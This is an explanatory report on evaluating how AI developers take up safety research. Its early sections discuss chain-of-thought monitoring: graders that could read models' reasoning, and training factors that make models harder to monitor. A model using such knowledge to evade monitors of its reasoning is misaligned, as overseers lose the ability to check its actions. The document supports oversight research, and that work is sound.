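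OpenAI investigated whether its lapse had made models less monitorable and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Giving graders access to the reasoning had not measurably changed their scores, and the company's monitorability measure stayed roughly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the fault and found no difference, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

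Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the news had caused. The remaining concern is that a bias in the grader too small for these tests to detect could still matter over a very long training run. OpenAI treats the length of its runs as a trade secret. The reviewer added that the evidence would not convince someone who suspected the company of reporting selectively. A study of uptake can therefore rely on OpenAI's account as evidence that the lapse happened, but less so as evidence that it was harmless.

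### When a developer follows the advice and the reasoning still gets worse

An evaluator cannot infer from a model's reasoning whether its developer kept the rule. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows why. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" and reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Graders are only one possible cause. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports work by an OpenAI team that traced changes in two proxies for monitorability to several parts of development. Better initial training on text and some architectural changes help a model solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can give it more control over what it writes. The team expects models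 to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. A developer could therefore follow the advice fully and still lose much of the monitorability it was meant to protect.

Competition makes this worse. Constantin reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the joint statement, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. Davies and Bearman argue that most frontier developers value monitorability but may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without knowing that their rivals will too. This "convoy" configuration matters far more for choices of architecture than for graders, because a developer can easily hide the reasoning from a grader but could lose customers by giving up a more capable architecture. Astra also tested the "shop window". OpenAI's disclosure drew heavy criticism, including from a United States senator, but OpenAI had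 already decided to release the model.

The most informative evidence on the narrower question of who kept the rule would be a record of graders before and after a developer installed an automatic check. OpenAI has an installation date that allows this comparison. If its scanner finds no new exposure in models trained after that date, the execution configuration gains support. If graders keep reading the reasoning even though the scanner is running and someone has to act on its warnings, complexity is the better explanation. At Anthropic, the evaluator should ask the engineers who built the office tasks when they first heard of the rule, and who would have told them if they had broken it. If they say they never heard of it, the advice did not get from the researchers who agreed with it to the teams who had to apply it, and a scanner alone would not have fixed that.

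## Judging whether a configuration explains the difference

Both worked examples left more than one explanation possible, even after a close look at dates, documents and statements, as usually happens when comparing so few companies. To judge an explanation, a reader has to know whether it passed a test it could have failed or was fitted to events already known.

### Five developers and 2,048 rules

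Suppose an evaluator suspects that four conditions determine whether a developer uses the monitoring method from the earlier examples: most of its customers are businesses, a senior person supports the method, its staff have related experience, and a rival already uses it. Each condition is either present or absent, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible kinds of developer. A complete explanation is a rule that assigns "uses it" or "does not" to every kind.

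Five developers can settle at most five of the 16 answers. Even if they settle five, each of the other 11 could go either way, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 different rules fit the cases. For example, if the three developers that used the method all have business customers and a senior supporter, and the two that didn't use it have neither, then "business customers decide it" and "a senior supporter decides it" both fit all five cases. The two rules give opposite answers for a sixth developer with business customers and no supporter, and nothing in the first five cases favours either rule.

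More cases help, but not enough. Even if each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had a different combination of the four conditions, 2⁷ = 128 rules would still fit. Adding a fifth condition to rescue an explanation makes the problem much worse, because there are then 32 kinds of developer, and five cases leave 2²⁷ rules, about 134 million.

Researchers using qualitative comparative analysis list which combinations of conditions occur with an outcome and look for a simpler rule behind them. Fletcher, Jamal and colleagues (2016), in *Realist complex intervention science*, suggest it as one way to find out why health programmes have different effects in different places. But two reviews that set out to examine such differences could not, because the original studies had not reported the conditions. An evaluator of AI developers should therefore record the same conditions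 for every company from the start, including conditions that seem irrelevant to the first few companies.

Theory cuts the number of possible rules much faster than new cases do. Four conditions allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules. If the evaluator can assume that each condition may encourage a developer to use the method but never discourage it, only 168 remain before any cases are examined. The assumption has to be right, however, and it is doubtful for one condition, because a rival's use of the method may push a developer either way, as in the "convoy" configuration. Dropping the assumption for that condition leaves 400 rules. The evaluator also has to base the assumptions on something other than the five cases, or they will only reflect patterns in those cases.

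### A story that fits

An example from Pawson and Tilley shows how easy it is to come up with an explanation after seeing the data. Stephen Duguid studied a higher education course in Canadian prisons and compared the number of students who stayed out of prison after release with the number forecast using a standard statistical predictor. Among men from broken homes who had serious convictions and had dropped out of school, the results differed sharply by age on admission.

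| Age on admission | Predicted rehabilitation rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 43% | 69% |
| 22–25 | 43% | 41% |
| 26–30 | 40% | 41% |
| 31–35 | 40% | 57% |
| 36 and over | 47% | 89% |

Duguid suggested that the course sheltered the youngest men from the macho culture of the prison wings before they became part of it. For the oldest groups, the course may have been a last chance, or they may have matured. Men in their twenties may have taken a pride in their criminal status that education could not change.

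These explanations are sensible, but it would have been just as easy to explain the opposite pattern. If the youngest men had gained nothing, someone could have said they were too immature to study. The table was also one of dozens, and anyone who makes dozens of comparisons will find some striking differences by chance. Pawson and Tilley accept that these were hypotheses in development, which Duguid went on to refine with other subgroups and interviews. A fair test of the shelter explanation would check a prediction that goes beyond the table, such as that young men who started the course in their first weeks in prison should gain more than those who started after a year on the wings.

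### Writing the prediction down first

The simplest protection is to write down and date the configuration before looking at the evidence that will test it. Fletcher and colleagues similarly argue that reviewers of published research need a protocol fixed in advance to limit bias, and that realist reviewers often work without one.

Realists allow this looseness because they expect to revise their theories as they learn. The two demands are compatible if the evaluator keeps every version of the theory. Wong, Westhorp and colleagues (2016), in *RAMESES II reporting standards for realist evaluations*, ask evaluators to report changes to their questions, theories and plans. An evaluator can add the stricter rule that a case which prompted a revision does not count as evidence for the revised version. For example, the "exit door" explanation of text watermarks gained its condition about restricted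 detectors because Google did not fit the original version. Under this rule, support for the new version has to come from another developer.

Even when a decision is in the past, the evaluator can write down what they would expect to find under each explanation before reading the company's meeting notes or interviewing its managers. Each prediction should follow from one explanation but not from its rivals. If every explanation implies that managers discussed cost, finding that they did doesn't help the evaluator choose between them.

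### Finding traces of the reasoning

An outcome can fit a configuration even if nobody reasoned the way the configuration describes. Wong and colleagues warn that evaluators usually cannot observe mechanisms directly, so they have to look for evidence that the reasoning would leave behind.

Sometimes a count is enough to test an explanation, as the number of convictions could be in the property-marking trial. At a developer, the evidence may be in requests for information. Managers who rejected the monitoring method because of extra refusals would have asked for user tests, and managers worried about slower training would have asked for estimates of computing cost.

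The timing of evidence matters as much as its content. A memo sent to a manager before a decision is better evidence than an interview a year later, when the manager knows how things turned out and may have settled on a respectable reason for the decision.

Contrasts within one company also help here, because the evaluator can follow the same people as they reason about two results, but they add fewer independent cases than they seem to. A study of five developers and six safety results has 30 decisions to explain, but the same people and budgets shape several of them. If the correlation between decisions at one company is 0.4, the formula used earlier for care home records makes each company's six decisions equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2 independent ones, or ten across the study. This reduction applies when the evaluator studies something the whole company shares, such as its wealth.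 When the evaluator studies something that differs between two decisions, such as which product the result affects, the similarity between decisions at one company is an advantage.

### Weighing evidence in numbers

Pawson and Tilley accept an explanation when the mechanism "makes sense of" the outcomes and the evaluator has ruled out as many rivals as is practical. But several rivals may make sense of the same outcomes. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, makes the evaluator ask how well each of them does so:

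odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under one explanation ÷ chance of it under the other)

Suppose a developer left the monitoring method out of its app, and an evaluator thinks it equally likely that managers feared losing users or that they objected to the longer training. The evaluator estimates a 40 per cent chance of finding an internal forecast of lost users if the first explanation is true, and a 10 per cent chance if the second is. The evaluator then finds such a forecast. Because this is four times as likely under the first explanation, the odds become four to one in its favour, and its probability rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

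The chance of finding no forecast is 60 per cent if the explanation is right and 90 per cent if it is wrong, so a failed search lowers the explanation's probability only to 40 per cent. Companies lose and withhold documents, so failing to find one is weak evidence against an explanation even where finding it would be strong evidence for it.

These figures are invented, and in a real study they would still be judgements, so the evaluator should try other values. If the forecast had a 20 per cent chance of existing under the second explanation, because the company routinely forecasts user numbers, the result would be 67 per cent instead of 80. A second, independent document that was also four times as likely under the first explanation would raise the probability from 80 to 94 per cent, but a newspaper article about the same forecast would add nothing.

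Leaving an explanation off the list causes a larger error. Perhaps engineers distrusted the university team's work, and a manager ordered the forecast afterwards to supply a better-sounding reason. If all three explanations start out equally likely, and the forecast is as likely under this one as under the fear of losing users, the probability that managers feared losing users is 44 per cent. The earlier calculation was correct, but it compared only the explanations someone had thought of. Publishing the list and the judgements lets a reader add missing explanations and dispute the judgements.

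### Loose use of context and mechanism

Evaluators need to agree on what counts as a context or a mechanism before they can judge whether a configuration explains a difference, and critics have good evidence that many don't. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo found 283 published realist evaluations, of which only 167 explicitly reported contexts, mechanisms and outcomes. Only 102 linked the three in configurations with a single mechanism each, which they describe as the advised practice. They also cite *What is this thing called a mechanism?*, by Lemire, Kwako and colleagues, which found that many of the "mechanisms" in such studies were really programme components or activities.

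Evaluators also use "context" in different senses. Nielsen, Lemire and Tangsig (2022), in *Unpacking context in realist evaluations*, reviewed how evaluators use the concept because systematic knowledge about its use was limited, although it is central to the method. Greenhalgh and Manzano found two meanings in the studies they read. Some researchers treat context as a set of observable things, such as places, staff or funding, that switch a programme on or off. Others treat it as relationships and rules that go on shaping how people respond. The first meaning encourages readers to copy the observable things. For example, a rival could match an AI developer's number of safety researchers by hiring, but hiring alone would not create a relationship in which the head of training has to answer their objections.

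Defenders have two replies. Greenhalgh and Manzano argue that nobody can define context in general, because what matters depends on the puzzle being studied, but that evaluators can still generalise about how contexts and mechanisms interact. Others have tried to sort contexts into types. *Categories of context in realist evaluation*, which draws on a study of English programmes to improve patient safety, includes a structural group of networks, hierarchies, markets and organisations. In a study of developers, this group would be a useful prompt to ask about ties to outside researchers, who can overrule whom, how easily customers can leave, and how the company divides its work.

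The charge of looseness is largely true of published studies, and a better definition alone won't fix the problem. A more practical step is to have two people separately label the contexts, reasoning and outcomes in the same interview transcripts. If they often disagree, the configurations are not yet clear enough to test.

### Porter's objections

A more basic criticism is that the theory behind the method is confused. In *The Science of Evaluation* (2013), Pawson dismissed critical realism, the philosophy of Roy Bhaskar from which realist evaluation grew, as useless for applied research. Porter (2015), in *The uncritical realism of realist evaluation*, replies that Pawson misread it. He accuses Pawson of mixing up what exists with how researchers find out about it, and shows that Pawson quoted only the first half of one of Bhaskar's sentences as proof that Bhaskar put theory above evidence.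 In the omitted half, Bhaskar wrote that only empirical work could justify the theory.

Porter's evidence of misquotation is convincing, but an evaluator can use realist methods well without deciding who understood Bhaskar correctly. Two of Porter's other objections matter more in practice.

The first is that Pawson and Tilley put both resources and people's reasoning into "mechanism". Porter counts only the resources as a social mechanism, because people can think and choose, and social structures cannot. He proposes a new formula:

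contextual mechanisms + programme mechanisms + agency = outcomes

Here "agency" means people's own interpretations and choices. Under the formula, the evaluator must study the programme and its setting in one step and people's experience of them in another. Dalkin and colleagues answer much of this practical complaint by separating resources from reasoning, although they call both "mechanism". With either version, an evaluator of AI developers would have to ask what a manager thought of a safety result rather than infer it from the company's circumstances.

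Porter's second objection concerns values. He thinks evaluators should state the values behind their choices of what to study and what to count as success. Otherwise they may help officials run a programme smoothly without asking whether it is good for the people it affects. He would judge a programme partly by whether those people feel it meets their needs or find it alienating.

This objection applies to research uptake, because "uptake" implies that using a result is better than not using it. A developer's text watermark counts as successful uptake, but it may burden someone who writes in Polish and has a chatbot translate the text. An evaluator who accepts Porter's point would interview that writer as well as the company's managers, and would state at the start why the safety result deserves to spread.

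### Whether trials would do better

Other critics think realists gave up too much by turning away from randomised trials. In *Realist randomised controlled trials*, Bonell and colleagues (2012) agree that evaluators should ask what works for whom, and that many trials have neglected the question. But they argue that without a proper comparison group, a realist can show that an explanation is plausible but not that it is probable.

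Their example is a South African programme that combined small loans with health education to prevent HIV. Suppose that, without a trial, researchers found lower infection rates in villages where the programme ran and many girls had been leaving school. The loans might have protected girls by keeping them in school, which would be a reasonable conclusion, but the programme might also have gone to the villages most determined to reduce HIV, or to villages where infections were unusually high and about to fall anyway. Bonell and colleagues add that Pawson and Tilley rely on comparison groups without always acknowledging it. The predicted rates in the prison study came from earlier prisoners, who served as a comparison group.

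Another of Pawson and Tilley's cases supports the criticism. In one police district of Charlotte, North Carolina, thieves were taking appliances from newly built, empty houses. The criminologists Clarke and Goldstein helped the police persuade 12 builders to wait until someone moved in before installing plug-in appliances. Thefts of these appliances fell from 4.0 to 1.6 per 100 houses. Among 47 builders who did not take part, they fell from 4.1 to 1.8. Pawson and Tilley attribute this second fall to a "diffusion of benefits", in which thieves come to expect less from any new house. Thefts rose slightly in the city's other police districts, which fits their explanation but would also fit any other cause limited to that one district, such as the arrest of a few active thieves. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to check whether thefts from the non-participants' houses fell most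 near the participating builders' sites.

Bonell and colleagues would keep random assignment but design trials to answer realist questions. These trials would test a programme's components separately and together, measure the steps by which the programme is supposed to work, and run in several contexts chosen in advance to test a theory. Fletcher and colleagues extend the idea to every stage of a programme, from design and piloting to wider use.

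Some realists reply that such a trial is not realist. A table in *Can “realist” randomised controlled trials be genuinely realist?* contrasts two meanings of "mechanism". Many trial researchers mean a variable that comes between cause and effect and explains why they are correlated, whereas realists mean an unobserved cause. A trial can show, for example, that a parenting course improved children's behaviour mainly where parents' skills improved, but a realist would still want to know why the parents used those skills.

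The objection is correct that the two differ in meaning, but this does not make them incompatible. A trial can rule out an explanation whose measurable steps never happened, and interviews can explore one that the trial does not rule out. Even Porter treats randomised trials as a workable substitute for laboratory experiments in evaluation.

Nobody can randomly assign frontier developers to read a paper, but a developer could run a trial among its own teams. Suppose 40 teams build training tasks, and the company wants to stop graders from reading the model's written reasoning. It could give ten teams an automatic warning, ten a named person responsible for checking, ten both, and ten neither. If warnings reduced mistakes only where someone was responsible for acting on them, the trial would be stronger evidence for that configuration than a comparison of companies. As in Charlotte, the benefits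 might spread to other teams. If engineers who weren't given the warnings heard about them and checked their own graders, the difference between groups would understate the effect.

### Would it work here?

If the trial succeeds, another developer might consider copying the automatic check. Roger Gomm's checklist, used earlier to suggest conditions for a configuration, is meant for this kind of decision. Pawson and Tilley's version is a grid, and each row also includes the question of whether the new place could or should change to match the original. The table applies this grid to the check on graders.

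| Row | Where the check worked | Where someone proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | What does the check detect, and when does it run? | Would the same version work with this company's training software? |
| Resources | How much time did engineers spend building and maintaining it? | Who can spare that time, and from what? |
| People | Did the person responsible understand the graders and want the rule to succeed? | Is there such a person, or would the company have to hire one? |
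| Institutional factors | Could that person stop a training run? | Who would have to agree to a delay? |
| Environmental factors | Did a regulator or outside reviewer ask about graders? | Does anyone outside ask this company? |
| Measures | Did the company know how often graders read the reasoning beforehand? | Can this company measure that now? |
| Procedures | What did teams do after a warning? | Would teams here do the same? |
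| Outcomes | What did the check prevent, and what did each prevented mistake cost? | Does this company already prevent such mistakes in another way? |

The last column helps keep companies from copying a practice they don't need. A company with three task-building teams may need only a conversation, and one that never gives graders access to the reasoning has no use for the check.

Filling in this grid for every new case is slow, and realists have wondered whether they could share what they already know. *Feasibility and desirability of a realist CMOC database* (Renmans, Westhorp and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to collect published configurations so that novices could study good examples and evaluators could build on each other's findings. Renmans recruited 22 experts and asked them to judge 27 configurations in a series of surveys. Seventeen answered the first survey and five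 answered the last, and he abandoned the database.

One reason was the workload, and another was that the experts could not agree on names. One configuration described patients with a similar illness who met as a group and gained confidence in their abilities. Ten experts answered a question about whether "social comparison" was the right term. Four accepted it, one did not know, and the other five suggested peer support, reciprocity, social identification, social solidarity and "social exposure-driven self-help". Someone searching the database for one of these terms would have missed entries that used the others. The experts also disagreed about whether a configuration may contain several mechanisms, and some thought that short statements lost the detail of the explanations behind them.

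Renmans and colleagues still see ways to share findings. They consider it most promising to group them by families of programmes that rest on a similar theory, such as incentives, which include vouchers and performance pay. This resembles Pawson and Tilley's advice to break a programme into its component theories and look for earlier research on each. A study of AI developers could reuse findings about safeguards that inconvenience users, or about rules that many separate teams must follow, whether those findings came from AI or from hospitals.

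Theories at this middle level also last longer than the practices they explain. Bonell and colleagues give the example of ASSIST, a British programme in which influential pupils discouraged their classmates from smoking. A trial found that it worked, but it may stop working as schools and teenagers change. The theory that health messages spread through respected peers could still guide whatever replaces it. AI safety techniques date even faster, so an evaluator who records only which technique a developer used will soon have a finding about an obsolete one.

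### A dated prediction about another developer

Transfer gives an evaluator a real test, because the next company's decision is still unknown. To turn a finding into a prediction, the evaluator first rewrites it without the first company's name. OpenAI marks its text by default only where the EU AI Act applies, while Anthropic marks text worldwide and explains that it has no durable way to limit the mark by region. Together these give:

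*If a regulator can fine a developer for leaving out a safeguard that managers regard as a commercial cost, and the developer can limit the safeguard by region, managers will introduce it only where the fine applies.*

Next comes a company that did not help to produce the statement. xAI is a candidate, since the Future of Life Institute found no text watermark there in July 2025. The evaluator checks the conditions before predicting the outcome: whether managers see a watermark as a cost, whether xAI can limit one by region, and whether any American law requires one. If the conditions hold, the prediction might read:

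*On 31 December 2027, xAI will mark Grok's text by default for users in the EU but not for users in the United States.*

The evaluator should also write down what evidence will show whether the prediction held, such as xAI's own documentation or an outside test, and what each kind of failure would mean. If xAI marks text everywhere although it could limit the mark to certain places, the reasoning in the configuration is wrong or something stronger overrides it. If it marks no text, its managers may not fear the fine. If the United States passes a similar law in the meantime, the result will not count for or against the configuration.

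Results are easier to weigh when predictions have probabilities attached. Suppose a prediction has an 80 per cent chance of coming true if the configuration is the right explanation and a 40 per cent chance if the best rival is, and the two explanations are equally likely at first. If the prediction comes true, the configuration's probability rises from 50 to 67 per cent, and if it fails, the probability falls to 25 per cent. The failure would be more informative, so an evaluator who publishes only successful predictions leaves out the stronger evidence.

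### Reporting the evaluation

A reader can apply these tests only if the evaluator reports enough information. Wong and colleagues developed their reporting standard with 35 specialists from 27 organisations in six countries. Over several rounds in 2015 and 2016, the specialists rated proposed items for relevance and wording, and they agreed on 20.

| Part of the report | What it should contain |
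|---|---|
| Title and summary | (1) the words "realist evaluation" in the title; (2) a summary of the programme, questions, methods and findings |
| Introduction | (3) the purpose; (4) the initial programme theory; (5) the questions and scope; (6) ethical approval, or why none was necessary |
| Methods | (7) why the evaluator chose a realist approach; (8) the surrounding environment; (9) the programme itself; (10) the design; (11) how the evaluator collected data; (12) how the evaluator found respondents; (13) how the evaluator analysed the data |
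| Results | (14) who took part and what they contributed; (15) the main findings, linked to configurations |
| Discussion | (16) a summary of the findings; (17) strengths and limitations; (18) comparison with earlier research; (19) conclusions and recommendations; (20) funding and conflicts of interest |

Evaluators may use the list flexibly, but Wong and colleagues expect them to give a reason for any item they leave out. The list is designed to guide reporting, so a study could satisfy all 20 items and still reach the wrong explanation.

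About half the list would be easy for studies of AI developers. Item 9 is harder than it looks, because the company may treat its version of a safety technique as a trade secret, and the evaluator can describe only the published one. Item 11 calls for data on contexts, mechanisms and outcomes. Outcomes should be confirmed from more than one source if possible, but at a developer the second source is often the company too.

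Items 12 and 14 are the hardest to satisfy. The evaluator has to explain how the respondents were able to test the theory, but confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal may affect who talks. Former employees and enthusiasts will be easier to reach than a product manager who refused the method. Describing respondents is also risky when only a few people at a company could have known about a decision. The evaluator can give broad roles, report how many people supported each configuration, and identify the configurations that depend on a single person.

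Anonymity makes item 15 harder to meet, because Wong and colleagues want readers to see the data behind each inference, and a revealing quotation may identify the speaker. An independent researcher could read the transcripts in confidence and report whether they support the configurations. Ethics committees, which item 6 covers, would have to approve this in advance. They should also expect the list of interviewees to change as the theory does.

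Under item 17, evaluators should report limitations, including the difficulty of gathering evidence about mechanisms. Wong and colleagues quote an evaluation of a Canadian addiction programme as a good example. Its researchers noticed that participants rarely disagreed with the theory put to them, and suggested that agreeing may have been easier than objecting, or that satisfied clients had been more likely to take part. A study based on interviews arranged by a developer would need to consider both possibilities.

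Item 20 may be the most awkward to answer fully. People who understand frontier AI well enough to study it have often worked for a developer, received funding from one or hoped for a job there. A company may also grant interviews only to evaluators it trusts. The evaluator should disclose these ties, along with any right the company had to read or change the report before publication.
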